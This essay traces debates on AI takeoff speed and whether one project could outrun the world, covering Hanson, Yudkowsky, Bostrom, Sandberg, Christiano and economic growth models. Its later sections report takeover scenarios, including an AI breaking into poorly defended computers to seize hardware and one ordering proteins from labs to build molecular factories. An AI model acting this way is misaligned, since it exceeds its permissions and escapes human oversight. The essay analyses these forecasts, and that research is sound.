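His reason was that evolution had improved people in human history ("A" was "being optimized by 'B'"), whereas a seed AI would improve itself ("C" improving "C"). Hanson answered that cultures already do this, since they can change themselves by choosing to change what adults teach the young.

Hanson's example of cultures improving themselves shows that self-improvement doesn't have to be explosive. But cultures improve themselves through human brains, which don't get faster, so the example can't show how fast a seed AI would improve itself.

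### The Cro-Magnons

Both men discussed the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans who they said appeared around 50,000 years ago. On 8 September, Yudkowsky cited them as an example of a sharp breakthrough after ages of stability. He expected a seed AI to follow the same pattern, making little progress for a long time and then undergoing a "self-enhancing rise of the Cro-Magnons".

As part of his argument from growth modes, Hanson replied that their growth rate had jumped but their numbers had not. He added that such events were short only compared with a million years.

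Yudkowsky answered that population was the wrong thing to measure. Evolution had sharply raised intelligence, and intelligence had then raised the growth of culture and population. But intelligence hadn't improved evolution or itself, so there was no feedback loop to cause an explosion. The lack of an explosion in the past therefore proved nothing about AI.

This is a good answer to Hanson, but it also undermines Yudkowsky's use of the example. If Cro-Magnon intelligence didn't improve itself, the Cro-Magnons' rise can't illustrate what a self-enhancing program would do. By 17 September he was using the example only to argue against reasoning by analogy in general. He asked whether anyone could have predicted the Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from the Neanderthals. He imagined the Neanderthals objecting that however clever a super-Neanderthal became, there were only so many bananas to pick.

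His better point was that anyone who counts only from the last breakthrough will find nothing but small improvements. A list of five breakthroughs calls for the same caution, because it leaves out everything that happened between them.

### What a model and an analogy can support

Yudkowsky said he was simulating a "highly abstract system", not drawing analogies. But some of his inputs came from the history he ruled out. On 8 September he supported his pattern of snaps and bottlenecks by saying that all current AIs behaved that way. Hanson told him that he did seem to be making analogies, "but with your impression of AI progress". AI research and particular learning programs were both on the list that Yudkowsky rejected a week later.

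An untested model can still show that an outcome is consistent with what people know, or expose a hidden assumption in someone else's forecast. Yudkowsky claimed little more for his own theory when he wrote that it had advanced far enough to disprove but not to prove. He then went further and called a slow, humanly understandable future impossible, but finding a flaw in an analogy removes only one reason to expect slow growth.

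The model also couldn't predict a speed. On 10 September Yudkowsky gave an equation in which an AI's progress depends on its own level, then offered to bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow it. His list of assumptions behind a singularity included the claim that intelligence above a certain level can "rapidly improve itself", which was the point in dispute. On 18 September Hanson asked him to define "rapidly", "short time" and "self-sustaining" more precisely. To justify a figure, Yudkowsky would have needed to succeed on a smaller scale, for example by correctly predicting how far some simple self-modifying program would get before it stalled.

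Analogies have a different weakness, which is that they hold only where the same cause is at work. We can't infer the pace of machine research in calendar time from human history, because human brains did all the work. But the tendency to find easy improvements before hard ones doesn't depend on what kind of mind is looking. Hanson's list would be good evidence for any feature that all ten processes share, since ten very different mechanisms would have produced it, but he didn't go through the list to show that small improvements dominated in each case. The processes also run at such different speeds, from the evolution of species to the yearly improvement of chips, that they can't support one forecast of how long a takeoff would last.

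Hanson's method doesn't always support his conclusion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses an analogy from the history of language models to support a sudden takeoff. It argues that researchers who find a new approach soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. If someone discovered a better approach than today's, there might therefore be no long series of refinements to slow the takeoff. The post also expects the new approach to need little computing power and no large body of training data, two differences that would make the takeoff faster still. But it says that such analogies aren't strong evidence either way, and the two differences concern an approach that nobody has found yet.

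## Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

If somebody did find a much better approach to AI, much would depend on how long everyone else took to copy it. If rivals needed years, the owner might gain power over all of them, whereas a discovery they could match within weeks would speed up progress worldwide.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects improve along the same curve, with one six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, six months is a quarter of a doubling, so the leader is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. That advantage would be useful to a company but wouldn't let it dictate to anyone. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead and 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. For a delay L and a doubling time T, the ratio is 2^(L/T).

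| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.03 times | 1.19 times |
| One year | 1.06 times | 1.41 times |
| Six months | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| One month | 2 times | 64 times |
| 2.3 weeks | 3.7 times | about 2,500 times |

The bottom row uses a doubling time that Hanson derived from past growth modes. He applied it to the whole economy, so he was not predicting that any one project would get 2,500 times ahead.

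The table keeps the delay fixed while everything else speeds up, but rivals with faster tools may also copy faster. If capability doubles every month and the delay shrinks from six months to one week, the leader is only 17 percent ahead, slightly less than in the two-year case. Fast growth therefore produces a decisive lead only if copying does not speed up as much.

A project could also be far ahead of its nearest rival and still be much smaller than the rest of the world combined. Like the new sector in Hanson's growth scenario, a project that starts at a millionth of the world economy needs 20 doublings to match everyone else, which takes 20 months at one doubling a month. Until then, others could buy, rob, regulate or attack it.

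### Drexler's assemblers

People who expected a winner within weeks usually relied on molecular nanotechnology, which Clemmensen distinguished from making very small structures in general. They counted above all on the assembler's ability to copy itself. If each assembler took an hour to make a copy (an invented figure), one assembler would become more than a trillion in 40 hours, provided materials and energy didn't run out.

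The fast camp needed something like molecular nanotechnology to answer More's objection that even a very fast mind has to wait for physical work. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), described factories that would work at molecular speed, which gave others a reason to believe that matter could change almost as quickly as software.

Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, wrote that preliminary studies had found the strong form of nanotechnology compatible with all known physical principles. The remaining problem was how to start, since it is hard to make the first nanomachines without nanomechanical tools. As a sign of progress, he cited researchers who had spelled out IBM's trademark with 35 xenon atoms, though arranging atoms on a surface falls far short of building a machine that can build other machines.

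Drexler also reasoned that the first nation to develop nanotechnology would become the world's dominant power, "the Leading Force", according to an account by the science writer Ed Regis that Michael Anissimov quotes. That nation could build weapons no other country could defend against. Drexler therefore thought it crucial that a free democracy develop the technology first.

In a post of 8 September, Bostrom based one of the shortest timetables in the 1998 discussion on assemblers, and called it the nanotech-uploading argument. Assemblers would make it possible to upload human minds and build very fast computers for them. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. An upload running on it would live through a million days, or about 2,700 years, in one day of outside time.

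The uploads would use those years to design better computers. They would control a laboratory that worked at molecular speed, so they wouldn't have to wait for people to run their experiments. With enough raw materials in stock, they could build larger computers and then machines to gather more materials. Bostrom thought all this could happen in less than 24 hours. A rival that uploaded its first mind a day later would face opponents with 2,700 more years of experience.

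The argument's strength is that nobody has to understand intelligence well enough to program it. But the 24 hours begin only after someone has built an assembler, scanned a brain in enough detail, and supplied the copy with a fast computer and a laboratory. Those steps might take decades, and rivals could watch and imitate them.

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom had pointed out another difficulty. To a mind running a million times faster, the outside world would seem to run a million times slower, which would cause psychological problems and make the mind's sensory input hard to interpret. He concluded that simply copying a brain and speeding it up would not work, though he believed there were better ways to create a fast mind.

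### Bostrom's three claims

In his symposium comment, Bostrom treated verticality (very fast progress), superintelligence and unpredictability as separate claims. He had made part of this distinction a year earlier, when he suggested keeping "singularity" for immensely accelerated change and using "horizon" for the limit of prediction.

Bostrom asked what people would say if the first two claims came true and the third turned out false. They could say either that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but thought people had to settle it to avoid misunderstanding each other.

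He thought nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity, but he expected nanotechnology and superintelligence each to lead to the other soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would supply hardware more powerful than a brain, on which researchers could run neural networks or evolve programs by trial and error. He suspected this would produce superintelligence fairly soon, perhaps in as little as a few years. If the software proved too hard, uploads might come first, and if uploading also failed, the singularity would be delayed.

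A project that mastered either technology would soon have both, which is one reason to expect a single winner. But by Bostrom's own estimate, if nanotechnology came first, superintelligence would follow a few years later. Other countries could build assemblers in that time.

Bostrom raised the possibility of a single winner only in passing. He was arguing that the world after the singularity would be partly predictable, and gave the example of several independent agents competing, whose behaviour would follow from economic rationality. He added in parentheses that he suspected there might not be several.

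In the rest of his comment, he said he expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and to be powerful enough to shape the world according to those values. Its creators' choices would therefore set the world on a "track" that it would follow to the end. The number matters because if one project created the first superintelligence and nobody could catch up, that project would choose the track for everyone.

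### The singleton

In a post during the symposium, Bostrom defined a *singleton* as "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by nature and by standards it sets for itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the not-too-distant future. He linked to a paper on the subject that he called bulky and very unfinished.

In November 1998, Bostrom explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones, so it need not be a single giant mind. He said the concept had more to do with efficiency on a global scale. He contrasted it with one of Hanson's scenarios, in which competing colonists waste the resources of space in a race to claim them. A singleton could prevent such a race. The concept doesn't specify a goal, so a singleton might exist only to let people pursue their own goals without coercion. Bostrom was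 still looking for a really good definition.

On 19 September Mitchell Porter joked to the list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He said the result confirmed the singleton thesis.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton more fully, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a moral code that enough people enforced on everyone else. By then he was making a weaker claim, that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

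Nations could create a singleton gradually, by agreement, over centuries. Bostrom saw a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology as another plausible route, because the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. A hard takeoff makes the second route more likely, but evidence that a world government will eventually form does not support predictions of a hard takeoff.

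### A few weeks' lead in 1999

Members of the list discussed the military version of this question in January 1999. Billy Brown, who also challenged Hanson's use of economic growth as a measure, said the owner of the first general-purpose assembler would spend a few days building fabrication systems, then make supercomputers and conventional weapons. The computers would run engineering AIs to speed up research, and the weapons would guard the borders. Within a few weeks, the new hardware would exceed all the resources that existed before. The next country to build an assembler would follow the same curve, but too far behind to catch up unless it had much better AI.

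When someone on the list claimed that a lead of a few weeks would leave the second nanotechnology power "hopelessly outmatched", Sandberg asked, "On what assumptions do you base these predictions?" The most important assumption is that the assembler's owner already has software that can design almost anything, because without it the owner would have very few designs to build.

Brown agreed that the order of the inventions mattered. If automated engineering arrived well before the assembler, Brown feared a very short arms race and then a war fought with nanotechnology, which perhaps only some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders would survive. If primitive nanotechnology and automated engineering developed together, political institutions would have time to adjust. Yudkowsky thought the opposite, that primitive nanotechnology would lead to unstable competition and wars with "half-baked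 weapons", whereas instant mastery would let the winner take over the world "without much fuss". But he expected nanotechnology to start out primitive.

Yudkowsky's case for a quick victory assumes that the losers can't strike in time. Vinge's arms-race story, in which both sides take very big chances in the final hours, shows why they might try. A government that expects to be helpless next month has a strong reason to attack this month, so a lead may be most dangerous before it becomes decisive.

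In a later post that month, Brown described a gradual transition as one of the more likely scenarios. The cost of designing advanced products would fall from billions of dollars to nothing, and military nanotechnology would still cost money in the meantime. He could see arguments for a transition lasting anywhere from a few minutes to a few decades, depending on how hard AI and intelligence enhancement turned out to be, which leaves open whether one project could dominate.

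In June another member of the list expected competition to work much faster. This member predicted that if the first developers were foolish, "the smart people" would have a competing product in a few months, and that a government that seized the technology would lose the race. A few months is a short delay in an ordinary industry, but at Brown's growth rates the followers would already have lost by then.

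### The Assembler Breakthrough

In *Geniebusters*, Lyle Burkhead (1999) attacked the premise that a working assembler could appear all at once. He asked whether someone was going to design an entire "universal assembler" in advance, so that it would suddenly come into existence once set in motion. If not, its makers would have to develop it in stages, like other machines. Early versions would do only a few things, and rivals would have time to respond to each one.

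Yudkowsky called Burkhead's website a straw-man argument. He quoted Burkhead's observation that nobody on the list had tried to defend the "Assembler Breakthrough" as *Engines of Creation* described it, and that even hostile critics said it wouldn't happen. Burkhead answered that he was arguing against Drexler's own published statements, and that Drexler had recently written that he would change little in the book.

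Yudkowsky may have been right that more recent discussions of nanotechnology were more careful than the book. But some forecasts of sudden dominance still relied on something very like the breakthrough, and it was fair to ask the forecasters to defend it. In November 1999, M. E. Smith defended Burkhead by comparing nanotechnology to nuclear power. The promise of energy "too cheap to meter" had rested on the fact that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, but this did not make power stations cheap.

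Chemists had more basic doubts. MIT Technology Review reported in an early article on Drexler's movement that few experimenters in chemistry, physics or materials science accepted the idea of mechanical assemblers on a microscopic factory floor. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides thought enthusiasm for most of these ideas had, if anything, declined as expertise in making small structures grew. He still credited Drexler with trying to imagine what such a world might be like.

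Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. One may still be possible, but the scenario in which nanotechnology comes first and supplies the hardware for AI is ruled out, because today's AI systems already run on conventional chips from conventional factories. Anyone who still expects assemblers to produce a sudden takeover must suppose that a superintelligence would invent them, and it would have to use existing laboratories and suppliers.

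### Sandberg on how technologies spread

Sandberg's symposium comment dealt with the other half of the ratio in the table, the time rivals need to catch up. If technology accumulates faster than knowledge of it spreads, he wrote, differences between groups will grow, and exponential growth will make them grow exponentially. He considered this a real possibility. Rich countries could already afford more of the scientists, engineers and businessmen who make growth faster, while researchers in many poor countries couldn't afford the important journals.

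But he saw strong forces working the other way. New products seemed to be spreading through society more quickly than older ones had. In Sweden in the 1980s, the mobile phone was nicknamed "yuppie's teddy bear" because few people except the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable part of the population had one, and it was no longer a status symbol.

Trade spreads technology too. Even a group that is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from others. Information suits trade especially well because the seller keeps what it sells, and buyers who learn more become better customers. Scientists share results without payment, so someone who has contributed little can still use the whole field's knowledge.

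These forces work only if the leader takes part. A project that expects to win permanently has less reason to publish or sell, since better-informed customers could become competitors. Sandberg replies that isolation puts a project at a disadvantage. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise more, and a single development project may need experts from many fields. A small group is therefore unlikely to get far ahead in everything, and hiring the missing experts would make it larger.

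He asked how large a group would have to be to keep developing indefinitely on its own, and guessed that it would be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This is a good argument against the idea that a company with one assembler and fifty employees could outrun the rest of the world. It is weaker against a project whose AI can run as a million copies, each with a different specialty. Such a project might have as many minds as a small nation, though it would still lack the mines, power stations and workshops.

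### What makes a technology dominant

Sandberg defined a "dominant technology" as one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He set four conditions. No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner must be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing something similar, and must be able to detect such attempts. The owner must also be clearly willing to use the technology for domination, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

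Sandberg's counterexample was nuclear weapons. The United States had them first but could not control their development elsewhere. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American one. The nuclear powers later discouraged others from building such weapons, but none of them gained power over all the rest. He thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would be equally unlikely to become dominant, because each would emerge amid plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes.

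The comparison shows that even a four-year lead in an extremely destructive weapon doesn't guarantee control of the world. But a bomb doesn't help its owner design the next one, so the American lead didn't compound. A self-improving AI might extend its owner's lead every week. It might also help the owner find and sabotage rival projects, which would help meet the conditions that the United States didn't. The condition about willingness would remain, since somebody would still have to choose domination or build a machine that chose it.

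Sandberg concluded only that simple views of exponential change fail in complicated growth processes, not that the levelling forces always prevail. He thought intelligence amplification would greatly speed up growth but could also greatly speed up the spread of technology, so it was not obvious to him that differences would increase.

### Growth as a shared product

Hanson doubted that an isolated project could keep up with the world, let alone outrun it. On 8 September he wrote that "growth is social", because the world economy improves as a whole and no single creature improves itself. If intelligence means everything a person knows and can do, as it does to a six-year-old, people today are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson argued that much of this intelligence lies in how people organise their societies.

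However, a project can keep its own ideas secret and still read everything that outsiders publish. Its advantage then depends on its share of the world's new ideas. A project that produces 1 percent of them can use 100 new ideas for every 99 that its rivals can use, which is hardly a lead, while one that produces 90 percent can use 100 for every 10.

Every firm and laboratory so far has been much closer to the first case, as Hanson's argument requires. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have to reach the second. The disagreement over concentration therefore depends on the earlier one about speed, because a program could produce most of the world's useful ideas only if it improved much faster than everyone else's research combined.

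### Leads between AI developers

So far, leading AI developers have struggled to stay far ahead of their rivals. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest language model when it appeared in March 2023, but a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. By September 2026 OpenAI was first again on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, reported comparable results for it, and let anyone download it. Both cases date from before AI did much of the research, so they show how quickly human researchers can copy each other's work.

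Automating AI research could make a six-month delay matter much more. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, so a developer six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to get the same result, which it can get by buying more chips. If automation made research ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues thought possible within a year and a half of complete automation, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at today's rate. The follower would then need 243 times as much computing power, more than any budget could cover.

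There is little sign yet that one company has a monopoly on automated research. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported a steep rise in their use of AI for research during 2026. But they measured different things, so their figures can't show which is ahead, or whether smaller developers are falling behind both.

Developers also sell access to their models, so a competitor's researchers can use them. Sandberg expected this kind of trade to limit differences. It would no longer do so if a company kept its best research model for itself. Outsiders might then not learn how large the gap had become until the company released something the model had helped to build.

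## How the arguments returned in later takeoff debates

Hanson reopened his dispute with Yudkowsky in 2008 with the example of a company that keeps its best tools for itself and uses them to make better ones. This debate descends directly from the one in 1998, since both men repeated and revised their earlier arguments. Other writers reached similar conclusions from different starting points. An economist who finds that slow tasks hold back fast ones agrees with More, but may not have got the idea from him.

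### Hours, weeks or decades

Yudkowsky turned Vinge's phrase into a definition in June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defined a hard takeoff as a rise from human-equivalent intelligence or less to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". A table in the same document has "weeks or hours" instead, and contrasts this with a "slow takeoff" of months or years. The glossary has no entry for a soft takeoff.

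Yudkowsky now used the idea mainly to argue for precautions. A careful forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a careful engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought the designer of an AI was in the engineer's position and should plan for a hard takeoff, even if a cautious forecaster would assume a slow one. One of his precautions was a "controlled ascent" feature, which would save the program and halt it if its improvement suddenly accelerated.

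The bridge argument is sound, but it supports only the precautions. Yudkowsky also wrote that he considered an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome, a view he based on the same theory of self-improvement as before. One assumption he thought safe for forecasters but not for designers was that an AI must cooperate with people and work within the existing economy. Max More had made almost the same claim at the symposium.

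Later writers changed the boundaries between takeoff speeds. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the three speeds Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and notes that the criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

| | Fastest kind | Middle kind | Slowest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hard: hours to days, or to weeks | None | Slow: months or years |
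| Vinge, in later interviews | Hard: hours to a few months | None | Soft: years or decades |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast: minutes to days | Moderate: months or years | Slow: decades or centuries |

A three-month transition is therefore hard by Vinge's definition, slow by Yudkowsky's and moderate by Bostrom's. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, follows Vinge's usage and allows a hard takeoff to last for months.

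### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged from November 2008 on, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability through self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that can improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, long before almost anyone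 else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This combines two points he made to Yudkowsky in 1998, that growth is social and that it comes mainly from many small improvements. Engelbart is a better example than any Hanson used then, because Engelbart was trying to do what UberTool planned. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, so his failure is weak evidence about a program that can redesign the part of itself that does the thinking.

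They also argued again about which comparisons are legitimate. In 1998 Yudkowsky had rejected every historical analogy Hanson offered. Now he distinguished three kinds of problem. An engineer who understands every part can calculate a result nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. When a project resembles many earlier ones, it is better to assume it will go as they did. When the underlying causes change, he thought both methods fail and the best anyone can do is reason loosely about the new causes. He was happy to extend Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, but not past the point where machines replace the engineers who produce it.

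This is a more reasonable position than "none, of course", but it left him without numerical predictions. He recalled that when they met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking his theory against past growth rates, and that he himself had never thought of getting quantitative predictions from it. He would now say that engineers who think a million times faster ought to speed up progress, but not by how much, whereas ten years earlier he had put the singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI of superhuman scientific ability.

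Hanson was also uncertain about his method. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He described their largest disagreement as the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. On those figures, Yudkowsky could also have thought this outcome unlikely.

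The argument about the Cro-Magnons returned in a new form in 2008. In 1998 Hanson had pointed out that their numbers did not suddenly jump, and Yudkowsky had answered that intelligence was the thing to measure. Ten years later, Yudkowsky used the example of the first molecules that copied themselves. He argued that they mattered because their copying errors amounted to a search for better designs, not because of their total mass. If someone had replaced them all with a few dozen modern cells, the mass of living things would have collapsed while evolution advanced by billions of years. The example shows that output can be a poor measure of progress. It also makes Hanson's request for evidence harder to meet, since nobody has a good way to measure how far a search has got.

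### The soft takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from the same debate, is the closest match with 1998. He argued that when an AI's improvements feed back into the process that makes them, they should either peter out or "go FOOM". A gentle rise would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. In September 1998 he had told Hanson that the curve must be "either flat or sharp". The 2008 post also reuses his comparison between a human programmer and a painter with no visual cortex.

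Yudkowsky did add a mechanism, which was a sudden gain in hardware. Suppose that an AI on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It could break into poorly defended computers all over the Internet, or rent more computers legally. With 10,000 times the computing power, it might improve itself about ten times as fast. That alone would cut fifty years to five, which is still a soft takeoff by most definitions. But Yudkowsky argued that each later improvement would then apply to all the extra hardware, which might push the program past the threshold where gains sustain themselves. He contrasted human ancestors, whose brains grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

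In the comments, readers found the weak point in the argument. One asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely when he had just said that nobody could predict the path mathematically. Another took his equation for compound growth, y′ = m·y, and pointed out that *m* can have any value, so there is no keyhole and no line between fast and slow.

Yudkowsky answered that the keyhole was the range of speeds that people would find comfortable. He argued that most possible speeds are too slow to notice or too fast to follow, just as most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold for us. This is a better argument than the one about exact balance, but it treats the speed as a random draw. A commenter replied that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do all the work of improving it at first and its hardware comes from the human economy. A process that begins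 at human speed has to pass through the comfortable range as it accelerates, so the dispute is about how long it stays there.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the whole problem as one about returns, asking how much more thinking ability an AI gets when it invests its present ability in larger brains, faster brains or better designs. He cited two of Hanson's 1998 papers and quoted Sandberg's later complaint that models of an intelligence explosion were notably lacking.

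Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially when *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky stressed that he was using the reactor as a simple process to start with, not arguing from the analogy.

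| Return | Yudkowsky's name for it | His scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each further gain costs exponentially more effort. Even machines as clever as John von Neumann find the easy discoveries gone and are not worth their cost |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AIs do a growing share of the world's thinking, and economic growth rises gradually |
| *k* well above 1, with quick reinvestment | Intelligence explosion | One AI rewrites itself, acquires more hardware and then designs molecular factories |

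He attributed the second view roughly to Hanson, but added that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the third scenario, the AI emails genetic sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. He had described the same route to Hanson in 1998, with a protein synthesiser as the first step.

The reactor example also separates two questions that Yudkowsky had treated as one in 1998. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear only after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which appear almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before it can use its latest improvement is like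 Fermi's reactor, and one that only has to restart its program is like the faster, hypothetical reactor.

Yudkowsky had now accepted Hanson's 1998 view that the dispute was about returns on investment. He still wanted to derive those returns from underlying causes instead of extending historical trends, and he presented their size as an open problem. Economists who estimate the returns to AI research today are working on that problem with data he didn't have.

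This literature also shows Vinge's influence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, open their survey of the intelligence explosion with Vinge's remark that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The AI researcher Christiano was the next opponent to press Yudkowsky hard. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it earlier. He concluded that people will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, and that it will already have transformed the economy by then. He thought economic growth might reach 50 percent a year before it reached 100 percent, with years between the two rather than months or decades.

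Christiano made the claim testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Hanson's figure for 1995 was 3.4 percent, at which output takes about 21 years to double. Even the early stage of Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore more than five times as fast as the growth of the 1990s, and growth soon gets much faster.

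The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do everything people do and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3 percent a year, and shows all output relative to human output in year 0.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Growth of the total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 6% |
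| −2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 11% |
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 24% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 3.00 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years up to year 0 and doubles again in the following year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Growth still rises from 6 percent to over 100 percent in four years. The scenario for the 2040s that Hanson published in 2004, which he offered as a gradual change, narrowly fails to count as slow. If growth was 7 percent in 2041, the one year he left out, output rises by 98 percent from the start of 2041 to the end of 2044, just before it more than doubles in a year.

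The definition therefore concerns the shape of the curve more than its speed. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI development throughout, so powerful AI may arrive earlier than in a sharp takeoff, where AI helps only near the end. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also distinguishes between one system that outstrips the world and a population of AIs that speeds up the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this since 1998.

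Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the years before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano expected that everything would already be changing rapidly. He thought his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff would give people time to test AIs slightly below the human level and to bring in governments before the situation became desperate. Vinge had hoped for a soft takeoff for a similar reason. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would use the warning well, and pointed to how they had handled Covid.

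Output is also an awkward measure. If AI makes half of the goods people buy ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged, the same basket costs 55 percent of its old price. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about 50 percent, so an enormous technical difference barely changes the total. A military or political change might also become irreversible before growth figures moved at all. Finney had made a similar objection to Hanson in 1998.

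Christiano's approach led to explicit models such as Davidson's. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Carl Shulman, a guest in the 2008 debate, for introducing many of the core ideas, and Yudkowsky and Christiano for feedback. In Davidson's model, the computing power that developers can afford and the efficiency of their algorithms determine how quickly AI takes over tasks. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the model to estimate the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, assuming the latter arrives by 2100.

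| Length of takeoff | Counting cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Counting only AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months | about 10% | not given |
| Under one year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under three years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under ten years | about 80% | about 70% |

The two columns differ because AI would probably automate its own field first. By the time it could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, so a takeoff measured across the whole economy starts later. The figures are one person's judgment, and the post calls the 10 percent for the shortest takeoff especially uncertain. Yudkowsky's 1998 range of "between one hour and one year" still gets less than half of the probability, but not a negligible share.

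### What the economists added

Mainstream economists came to the subject later. In a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate and growth, asked whether cheap computing could make growth accelerate without limit. He argued that the answer depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it can replace them well, the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up a growing share of the total, and growth speeds up. If it can't, the lagging inputs take up a growing share of spending and hold growth down. He derived several tests from this, such as whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether capital's share of income was rising fast enough, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

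His tests come close to what Hanson asked for in 1998, a case for faster growth in standard economic terms. They are limited because they use data from before large language models. They would also miss the kind of hard takeoff Yudkowsky expected, because nothing would appear in the national accounts until the program's capabilities had already jumped.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described the lagging inputs more exactly in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which they first circulated in 2017. Production in their model consists of many tasks, each of them hard to replace with the others. A simple case shows what follows. Let machines do a share *s* of the tasks and become *m* times as productive at them, while the rest stay as they were. If the tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, total output becomes

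1/(s/m + (1 − s))

times what it was. The table uses a thousandfold improvement in the machines.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Rise in total output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

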